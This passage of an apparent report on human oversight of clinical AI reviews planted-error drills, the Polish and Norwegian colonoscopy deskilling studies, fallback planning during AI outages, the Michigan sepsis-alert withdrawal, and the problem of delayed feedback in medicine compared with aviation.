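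Hunter and colleagues have proposed a trial with about 150 medical students but have not reported running it. One group would answer exam questions without AI, a second would use AI, and a third would use AI with one or two planted errors and receive feedback on them. The trial would test whether this training changes what students do within the hour, but it would not show what doctors do months later.

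### How many planted errors are enough

A clinician who accepts a fraction *a* of wrong advice has a (1 − *a*)ⁿ chance of rejecting all *n* planted errors, if the errors are equally hard to spot and the clinician judges each one independently. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of wrong advice has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of rejecting all ten errors in a set of ten.

| Wrong advice the clinician accepts | Chance of a perfect score on 10 errors | Errors needed for a 95% chance of catching the clinician out at least once |
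|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 6 |

A strict pass mark is also unfair to good clinicians. A clinician who accepts only 5% of wrong advice has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong recommendations.

If one draft in a thousand contained a planted error, a doctor who sends 20 emails a day would receive one every 50 working days and would take more than two years to receive ten. The hospital may well have replaced the model by then.

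Based on these numbers, drills seem to measure a department reasonably well but individual doctors poorly. If 50 doctors were each shown ten planted errors, the hospital could estimate the share of errors they accept to within about four percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the doctors differ a lot. It could then compare two versions of the screen, or the department before and after training.

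### The Polish colonoscopy study

Drills and simulations test whether clinicians notice a bad answer from the AI. Clinicians may also get worse at finding the right answer themselves because a machine now does the work. This is called deskilling, and the best-known evidence for it in clinical AI comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI software marks anything on the video that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's skill at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

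Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. They had been doctors for nearly 28 years on average. After the AI arrived, the date of the examination determined whether the system switched it on or off. The researchers looked back at about three months on either side of its introduction:

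| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. That is about one patient in 17 who might have had an adenoma found if examined three months earlier.

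But the 6.0 points come from comparing two periods, and more than the use of AI changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over or under 60. They could not adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for more than a third of patients.

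Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. This is possible, but the counts cover only diagnostic examinations. If the same doctors had also been doing screening colonoscopies before the suspension, their total workload rose less than the counts did. Data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking, would help to show whether they were rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

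They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates did fall most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI. However, if chance alone had made rates high at some centres and low at others, the low rates should have risen, but they fell slightly.

The fall was also much larger among the five women in the group, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could have been chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women accounted for about two-thirds of that shortfall. Since there is no obvious reason why AI would deskill women in particular, it is more likely that something changed with a few doctors or their patients, or that chance exaggerated the difference.

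The doctors did slightly worse with AI than before it arrived, though this difference could also have been chance. If AI raises detection and nothing else changed, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully on all days, with AI making up for only part of it.

Osmani doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. That seems right, so *Endoscopist deskilling risk* may be the wrong title. But the distinction makes little difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed on a day without AI because the doctor had got used to waiting for the software to mark it.

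Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when software watches for polyps, a doctor may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. In their view, this need not harm patients as long as doctors keep the skills they need when AI is absent or misleading. The argument is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did stay the same, at about six per 100 examinations.

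Three of the study's researchers called it "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply and asked for better trials. The study gives hospitals good reason to measure what their doctors can do without AI, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much skill they will lose.

### A follow-up from Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, and the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

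| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly in any phase. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their unadjusted rate was still higher afterwards, but the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

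This result is reassuring but has limits. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a five-point fall after AI to a two-point rise. AI had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were nearly two years into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. The study would not have detected a loss that affected only very small polyps.

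The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day and loses it without warning, because its doctors will have had no time to readjust.

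Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

### Trainees who never learn

A trainee who has always used AI may never learn a skill, which Ong and colleagues call "never-skilling", or may learn it wrongly, which they call "mis-skilling". A before-and-after study like the Polish one cannot detect either problem, because these trainees have no earlier unaided performance to compare against. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it. Once every hospital uses AI, the second group will no longer exist, which is a good reason to measure trainees' unaided skills now.

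Ong and colleagues support their proposal to restrict trainees' access to AI by citing evidence that learners gain shallower knowledge from AI tools than from studying for themselves. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, worry that endoscopy trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the picture when AI was on. They recommend regular sessions without AI and formal tests of competence, which is milder than a ban.

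The limited direct evidence doesn't support banning AI during training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They studied only six people, so individual differences may explain the result. In Norway, AI neither improved the inexperienced doctors' later work nor clearly harmed it, but it helped while it was on. Denying them AI would have meant missing a sizeable polyp in about eight of every 100 patients.

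A trainee could instead work without AI while an experienced colleague watches the same screen. The trainee then has to search, and the patient still has a second observer. This takes senior doctors' time, which may be why a ban looks attractive.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers what doctors need before they adopt AI, core training, and how to stay competent. A panel of experts agreed on it by formal voting, which is a sensible method when there is so little evidence but doesn't show that the training works.

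### What unaided practice costs patients

Ong and colleagues don't say how much unaided practice a qualified clinician needs. A competent pilot can practise flying by hand in good weather with little risk to passengers, but a doctor practising without AI may miss a growth that the AI would have found.

The harm to patients from practising without AI depends on how much the AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI helps that much at a hospital that requires one colonoscopy in ten to be done without it, doctors there will miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000 than if they always used AI.

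Suppose that the practice prevents a six-point loss of unaided skill, as large as the Polish one, and that the AI fails unexpectedly for 1% of patients. The preserved skill would then help fewer than one of those ten patients. If the practice only prepared doctors for breakdowns, it would do more harm than good. But doctors also use their own skill when the AI is on, because they steer the camera and may see what the software misses. If practice raised detection by one percentage point among the other 900 patients, doctors would find adenomas in nine more of them, enough to offset the harm. No study has measured that effect, though the case for unaided practice in colonoscopy largely depends on it.

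The eight-point benefit may also be an overestimate. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if AI makes doctors worse on days without it, the comparison groups in those trials performed worse than they otherwise would have. In their own data, the gap between days with and without AI was only 2.9 points and could have been due to chance. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, adds that many of the extra adenomas are tiny, that AI leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. Patients examined on a day without AI may therefore lose less than the detection rates suggest.

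With many tools, clinicians can practise without AI while patients still benefit from it. A radiologist can record a reading before seeing the AI's, so the patient gets the benefit of both. The hospital also gets a running record of how well its radiologists do alone. Working unaided first is harder in colonoscopy, where the software marks the picture as the camera moves. Doctors could practise searching on recorded videos, but they couldn't practise handling the camera that way.

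### Regular tests for clinicians

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is practical for a whole department, but one doctor's results take a long time to build up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one doctor's detection rate, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the fall and another 820 from after it, whereas all 19 Polish doctors together did 795 before and 648 after.

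A standard test avoids this problem because the examiner chooses the cases and already knows the answers. The UK's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly benchmarks the people who grade its photographs, to keep their work accurate and consistent. Ong and colleagues describe this as one of the few examples in medicine. Most doctors face no such test after they pass their specialist examinations, even though researchers constantly benchmark the AI tools that advise them.

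The programme shows that regular testing is feasible, but it does not show that testing prevents deskilling. Photograph grading is also unusually easy to test, because the photograph contains everything the grader would normally see. Writing a fair test of whether a doctor can recognise sepsis at the bedside would be much harder, and a simulated case would probably be a fairer test than a set of questions.

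People may also try harder when they know they are taking a test. A screening service could avoid this by mixing old photographs, already graded by experts, into the day's work and switching off the AI for those photographs. Graders would know that this happens but not which photographs are part of the test, and no patient would be waiting for the result.

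## Fallback when AI fails and decisions that cannot be undone

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's sepsis model was sending too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. This required someone to notice the problem and someone with the authority to act on it, and staff then had to look for sepsis without the software. Practice without AI prepares staff to work unaided, but it doesn't determine who monitors the tool for failures or who may switch it off.

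### Four abilities

In resilience engineering, the field behind the FRAM method, Erik Hollnagel proposed that an organisation needs four abilities to cope with disturbances. In a unit that uses the imaginary sepsis adviser, they might look like this:

- To anticipate, the unit asks what could stop the adviser or make it wrong, such as a software upgrade or a new disease. It keeps a printed dosing guide by each bed.
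- To monitor, it tracks how many recommendations appear each day and how many rely on old blood pressure readings.
- To respond, it needs to know when to act as well as what to do. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare* distinguishes between using a prepared plan, altering existing work and creating something new. Staff might start with the printed guide, borrow a nurse from another ward if it slows them down, and improvise if the laboratory's computers fail too.
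- To learn, it reviews ordinary shifts as well as outages.

Most safety work starts with an accident, so reviewing ordinary shifts is unusual. *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* explains that resilience engineers think good and bad outcomes both come from everyday variation in how people work. An investigator who studies only the night when a nurse was too busy to chase a late laboratory result may not realise that the unit had relied on her calls on all the other nights.

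The four abilities depend on each other. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* points out that an organisation that fails to monitor for new risks cannot respond to them properly. The abilities give a hospital useful questions to ask, but it still has to decide how much monitoring is enough and how many staff to keep in reserve.

### Reducing the automation step by step

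Ong and colleagues recommend that clinicians adopt the pilots' rule of reducing or disconnecting automation they no longer understand. This fallback doesn't require anyone to prove that the system has failed. A crew confused by the programmed route might first give the autopilot a simple heading and altitude, then fly by hand if still confused.

The sepsis adviser could have similar steps. If doctors can't explain why it keeps recommending more fluid, the unit hides the recommended doses but keeps the summary of blood pressure and fluids on the screen. If the summary looks wrong too, the unit turns the adviser off and follows its ordinary sepsis protocol. One odd recommendation is a weak reason to do this, because good advice sometimes looks odd, but three in a shift that nobody can explain would be a much stronger reason.

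Turning off only part of a system can confuse people about which functions are still running. The Asiana pilot had disconnected the autopilot but thought the autothrottle was still controlling his speed. A nurse who sees that the doses are no longer displayed may assume that the software is still monitoring for deterioration. The screen should therefore show what the software is no longer doing.

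The rule also suits some tools better than others. A doctor can immediately ignore a suggested dose, but in the Swedish MASAI trial the AI's score determined which mammograms got a second reader. A radiologist who distrusted the score could not have restored double reading on their own. The rule comes from aviation, and Ong and colleagues don't test it in medicine.

### Operating limits

Pilots also avoid trouble by using automation only in certified conditions. The crosswind limit for automatic landings works because crews can check the wind speed before landing.

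Clinical AI often has no such measurement. A patient can fall within a tool's intended use and still differ from the patients it was tested on in ways that nobody on the ward can see. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a hip fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image. A new scanner could make such a model less accurate without any warning on the screen.

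Running a tool on live data can reveal these differences. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting.

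It is hard to predict which changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues list, among changes that could mislead a model, the switch to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. But when two hospitals made that switch, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no resulting shift in the data. Changes in how often a hospital ran two other blood tests did produce shifts.

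A hospital can still set some limits. The software could reject a patient below a certain age, an image from an untested scanner, or a record with no recent blood pressure. San Diego's COMPOSER goes further and withholds its score when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned trial of fracture-detection AI in which X-rays outside the intended use will go to standard care and the researchers will log each one. A rising number of refusals in such a log suggests that the patients or the equipment have changed. However, these limits won't catch differences that the software doesn't measure.

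### Anaesthesia with a manual mode

Closed-loop anaesthesia is probably medicine's closest equivalent to an autopilot. It goes beyond decision support because software controls the dose. A monitor uses electrical activity in the brain to estimate how deeply unconscious the patient is, and the software adjusts the flow of the drug to keep that estimate on target. The anaesthetist can override the software or switch to manual dosing if the patient's readings drift outside the expected range.

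Software can dose anaesthetic drugs well. In a randomised trial reported in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, it kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation properly controlled 87% of the time, compared with 65% when anaesthetists chose the doses. But someone still has to watch whatever the software does not control. In a burn surgery trial reported in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, software dosed the painkiller. Patients' sedation was on target only 37% of the time with the software and 43% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

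These results show how well software can control drugs, not how quickly anaesthetists notice a fault and take over. Anaesthetists can probably do this in time, because they are already in the room watching the readings, know how to dose by hand, and can stop a drug that wears off within minutes. A doctor covering two wards at night has much less chance of catching a bad recommendation from the sepsis adviser in time.

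### Outages and silent failures

An AI tool that stops working altogether is fairly easy to notice. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports that a tool for detecting rib fractures on chest X-rays was down for 14 days in 2023 because its processors were overloaded. The outage affected 3,610 examinations, but the usual radiology reports were still available because the tool ran alongside them.

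*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* reports that another fracture tool, for children, was unavailable on about 16 days of the study because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems. The researchers were switching the AI on only every second day, so the doctors were used to working without it. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* reasonably recommends on-site installation as protection against cloud outages, but the pediatric tool ran on the hospital's own server and still had these outages.

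A tool that keeps running but gives worse answers is more dangerous than one that stops working. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* reports a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in which a hardware failure scored 5 and an unreliable model scored 240. Much of the gap came from detectability, where a higher rating means a failure is harder to detect. The analysts rated the hardware failure 1 and the unreliable model 10.

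Older alerts that follow fixed rules can fail for years before anyone notices. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults at a Boston hospital. One was in an alert that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The drug's internal code changed in November 2009, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell slowly. More than three years later, a researcher demonstrating the system noticed that the alert didn't appear for his test patients.

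The researchers then plotted the daily count for every alert and found another failure. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, apparently because somebody had edited the wrong rule. By contrast, when an upgrade made the system recommend mammograms for a two-month-old boy, users reported the problem immediately. Missing alerts are less likely to be reported because staff never see them. A hospital could catch them by running a few fictitious patients through the software each morning and checking that the right alerts appear.

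AI can also fail in ways that a few test patients might not reveal. *Validation is not enough* describes models that still ranked patients in roughly the right order after their risk estimates had become inaccurate. If a model starts to estimate a 10% risk for patients whose real risk is 20%, fewer of them will reach the alert threshold. Detecting this from patients' outcomes takes time, so it also helps to monitor the incoming data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* monitored it using a rolling 14-day window.

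### What happened in Michigan

The Michigan case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has failed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted Epic sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% in the week starting three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the week starting three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

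Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that withdrew the model, call the extra alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from more than 400 extra alerts a day, and nobody measured how many were correct.

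Michigan may have been right to switch the alerts off whether or not they were correct, because alerts do little good if nurses have no time to respond. Wong and colleagues also note that many hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis.

### Who can switch it off

Michigan had a committee with the authority to act. Many hospitals are less organised, according to the interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Most institutions monitored their AI by ad hoc methods, and one chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier they had monitored nothing.

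*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance, so that staff don't have to argue about what counts as a failure while one is happening. Because a committee can't meet at 3 a.m., the senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend a tool such as the sepsis adviser on their own unit, but only the committee should be able to bring it back. This will cause some unnecessary suspensions, which is acceptable if the unit can manage without the tool for a night. Finlayson and colleagues add that clinicians who report a problem should hear that it has been noted and what was done about it, which is another use of closed-loop communication.

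### Who does the extra work

The best evidence on the work an AI outage would create comes from failures of other hospital computer systems. It is indirect, because those systems held records and test results rather than giving AI advice.

Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, were already studying workload at three Swedish emergency departments when a planned upgrade went wrong and the record system was down for 96 hours in total. One department had a shared spreadsheet for tracking patients and brought in a complete extra team, and its typical visit lengthened by 19 minutes. A small rural department had a whiteboard and an extra doctor, and its visits took no longer than usual. The third had an extra junior doctor but no backup way to track patients. Its typical visit lengthened by 76 minutes,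 and it was too stretched to take part in the workload survey. A whiteboard is a cheap precaution, although a comparison of three departments can't establish why the delays differed.

Clinical staff had suggested testing the hospitals' new system at full scale, but the organisation rejected the idea, mainly for lack of resources. The system then failed because its servers were too small.

An electronic pathology system at an English hospital failed for three weeks in 2016. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff. The hospital had no overall crisis plan and at first underestimated the problem. The laboratory normally handled about 2,000 blood samples a day and could not keep up on paper, so managers asked for urgent tests only and gave some wards priority. The hospital's own review found no harm to patients,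 although a pathologist described one patient who received unnecessary treatment.

Consultants there were mostly unconcerned about losing routine blood tests, and some pointed out that they had trained without so many. Junior doctors found the loss much harder. A hospital that loses its AI may see the same split, and the problem will get worse as doctors who trained without AI retire.

A backup can also fail along with the system it is meant to replace. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Most services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days. The researchers measured this over the internet, so they don't know how many patients were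 harmed. A backup spreadsheet on the same network as the AI would have been little use during the outage, which is a good reason to keep a backup on paper.

Losing an AI tool will be hardest for hospitals that have redesigned their work around it. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about services that use AI to give scan results while the patient is still in the room, where another product can't simply replace the tool.

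Breast screening shows how large the gap could be. In MASAI, AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.12. With AI, a service that screens 100 women a day would need about 112 readings and might employ enough radiologists for 120. If the AI fails and the service returns to double reading, it can finish only 60 women's mammograms a day, so after five days 200 women are waiting. When the AI returns, new patients take up 112 of the 120 daily readings, so clearing the backlog takes another 28 working days. The service could avoid this by keeping more radiologists or arranging to borrow some, though either would reduce the savings from AI.

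### Restarting

Switching an AI tool back on too early can cause new errors. If nurses recorded fluids on paper while the sepsis adviser was down, the software will restart without those records and may recommend more fluid for patients who already have too much. Staff therefore need to enter the paper records before restarting it. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* recommends planning this step in advance and naming who makes the decision to restart.

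After a power failure, entering the records and running some test cases may be enough. If the model itself became unreliable, the hospital should find out why before retraining it, and then test the corrected version silently on current patients. It should also keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

The value of a fallback or an extra check depends on what happens while people wait. A nurse can stop some actions, such as an infusion whose effects wear off in minutes. Doctors can repair some harms afterward, for example by giving drugs to remove excess fluid, but some delays cause harm that nobody can reverse.

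| Decision | Can anyone stop or undo it? | What does waiting cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a landing | Yes, until shortly before touchdown | Time and fuel |
| Removing an organ | Only before the surgeon removes it | Little for most planned operations, but a great deal if the patient is bleeding |
| Sending a patient home | Often, if somebody notices the mistake in time | A bed and another night in hospital |
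| Giving a clear result on a scan that shows cancer | Doctors can recall the patient but can't recover the lost months | Usually little, if a second reading takes a few days |
| Giving antibiotics for suspected septic shock | Doctors can stop the course the next day | The patient may get much worse within hours |

Some decisions can be reversed only for a limited time. The Asiana crew could have climbed away at 500 feet, but below 100 feet it was too late. In surgery, the best time to check an AI's reading of a scan is before the first incision. In aviation, waiting can also be unsafe, as when the Portland crew circled until they ran out of fuel.

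For suspected septic shock, it often makes sense to act first and check afterwards. A doctor can give the first dose of antibiotics and ask a senior colleague to review the diagnosis an hour later. Requiring the review first would spare some patients an unnecessary drug but delay treatment for those who need it most.

### When a check is worth the delay

A simple rule is to add a check before acting when:

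p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, H is the harm avoided by catching it, and c is the harm the delay causes. H and c must be in the same units, such as days of healthy life.

Suppose p is 0.05, d is 0.6 and c is 2. If the AI's error would lead a surgeon to remove a healthy organ, H might be 100. The check prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average, which is more than the 2 units it causes. If the error is a wrong dose that a nurse would soon notice and correct, H might be 20. The check then prevents only 0.6 units on average, so it does more harm than good. With these values of p, d and c, the check reduces harm overall only if H is above about 67.

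Small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer:

- If the second doctor sees the AI's answer first and anchors on it, d might fall to 0.3. The check then prevents only 1.5 units even when H is 100, and is no longer worthwhile.
- If the patient is unlike those in the tool's tests, p might be 0.2. A check then prevents 2.4 units even when H is only 20, so it is worth doing.
- If the check can happen while treatment begins, c is close to zero and almost any check pays, as long as staff have the time and can still reverse the treatment.

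The rule also does not account for good advice that the checker wrongly rejects. In the London simulation, doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations. Suppose a checker rejects only 10%, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of 15 units. That adds 0.95 × 0.10 × 15, or about 1.4 units, to the loss from checking. The total rises to 3.4 units, so even the check on the surgeon's decision is no longer worthwhile.

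Hospitals will rarely know these numbers accurately. They can estimate d from planted errors in training and p from expert review of past recommendations, but H and c are mostly matters of judgement. The rule is still useful for sorting decisions into those that need a check before anyone acts, those that can be checked afterwards, and those that need no extra check.

Some published proposals scale oversight to risk, but less precisely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review with a governance roadmap, recommends that hospitals recalibrate, restrict or withdraw a deteriorating model depending on the risk. This advice applies to a whole model, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which of the model's recommendations to check.

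MASAI came closer to testing the rule, because it reserved double reading for the mammograms with the highest risk scores. The result supports concentrating scarce checks where cancer is most likely. But the trial did not vary the checking according to how much harm an error or a delay would cause. To test the full rule, hospitals could randomly assign wards either to use it or to check every recommendation from the sepsis adviser, then compare how many harmful doses reached patients and how long patients waited for treatment.

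## Learning from outcomes that arrive late or not at all

To decide which AI recommendations to check, a hospital needs to know roughly how often they are wrong, so it has to find out what happened to the patients. Airlines have several ways to learn how a flight went, even when it landed safely. Hospitals have fewer, and they often learn little about the patients the AI did not flag.

### How aviation gets its feedback

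A pilot's first feedback comes from the instruments, which show the airspeed dropping within seconds if the nose is too high. Everyone on board notices a hard landing.

The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude for later use, and the cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said. After the Portland crash, investigators learned from the voice recording how the flight engineer had warned his captain about the fuel.

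Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) counted 46 American operators with approved programmes of this kind. The Asiana aircraft was descending far too fast at 500 feet. Another crew might descend that fast, land safely and never report it. From its flight data, an airline can count such approaches, see whether they cluster at one airport, and change its training before one ends in a crash.

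Flight data can show that an aircraft was sinking too fast, but often not why the crew let it happen. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that the best way to find out is to ask the people involved, who will usually answer if their names stay secret and they won't be punished. NASA has collected such accounts since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds.

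NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System partly to an incident in October 1974, when a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape and the airline told only its own staff. That December, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board.

Two analysts now screen each report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter for details, and they later remove the names and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, they alert somebody who can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. By the end of that year, the system had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem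 occurs.

After a serious accident, the NTSB investigates independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA. Hospitals usually investigate their own mistakes.

### What a clinician finds out, and when

What a clinician learns about the AI's advice depends on how they responded to it:

| Advice and response | What the clinician learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| The AI marks a spot on a mammogram, and the radiologist recalls the woman | Whether further tests found cancer | Usually within weeks |
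| The AI marks a spot, and the radiologist dismisses it | Nothing, unless cancer appears later and somebody tells the radiologist | Months or years later |
| The AI marks nothing, and the radiologist agrees | The same | Months or years later |
| The AI warns of sepsis, and the doctor treats it | Whether the patient recovered, but not what would have happened without treatment | Within days |
| The AI warns of sepsis, and the doctor waits | Whether the patient got worse, if the doctor is still on duty or checks later | Within hours or days |

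Suppose a radiologist dismisses 200 of the AI's marks in a year, four of which were cancer. One of the four women finds a lump and goes to another hospital. A different radiologist finds the other three cancers at the next screening, two years later. If nobody tells the first radiologist, the AI will seem to have been wrong all 200 times. The radiologist may then trust it even less, and become more confident each year that the distrust is justified.

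### Why experience may not teach when to trust an AI

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen. People must also be able to learn those regularities through long practice with adequate feedback. Feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds.

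Anaesthetists often get prompt, consistent feedback on their work. A drug lowers the patient's blood pressure within minutes, and it will act in much the same way on the next patient.

A doctor may struggle to learn when to trust an AI sepsis adviser. The adviser's errors may depend on something the doctor can't see, such as a nurse entering a blood pressure reading late. The vendor may also change the model, so what the doctor learned about the old version no longer applies.

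The doctor also gets few chances to learn. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 recommendations to one doctor in a year and 50 are wrong. If the doctor finds out about one error in ten, that is five a year. Five errors with different causes are unlikely to reveal a pattern, so a doctor could use the adviser for years without learning when to overrule it.

Other tools give better feedback. When colonoscopy software marks a possible polyp, the doctor can look at the spot and see within seconds that it is only a bubble. Doctors can probably learn from this which marks to ignore. But they get no such feedback on polyps that both they and the software missed.

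### Late and missing outcomes

In breast screening, even a conscientious radiologist gets few chances to learn from missed cancers. In the standard group of the MASAI trial, about 1.8 women per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year would give about nine such women a clear result, and some of those cancers could not have been seen at the time. The radiologist may learn about the others two years later, after forgetting the cases and possibly after the hospital has switched to a newer version of the AI.

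Some outcomes never arrive. Suppose an AI tool reviews 10,000 patients and flags 500. Doctors investigate all 500 and find disease in 100, but nobody investigates the other 9,500. If 25 of them have the disease, the AI caught 80% of cases, but if 100 have it, the AI caught only half. The hospital can't tell which from its records. It knows only that 20% of the flags were correct, and it may treat that figure as the tool's whole performance.

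### How treatment can hide a correct warning

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60, so 30 patients deteriorate. If the hospital counts an alert as correct only when the patient deteriorates, the alert will look 30% accurate when the true figure is 60%.

| Alert and treatment | Would deteriorate untreated | Deteriorate after treatment | Apparent accuracy |
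|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment saves half | 60 of 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Treatment saves five in six | 60 of 100 | 10 | 10% |
| A worse alert, and treatment does nothing | 30 of 100 | 30 | 30% |

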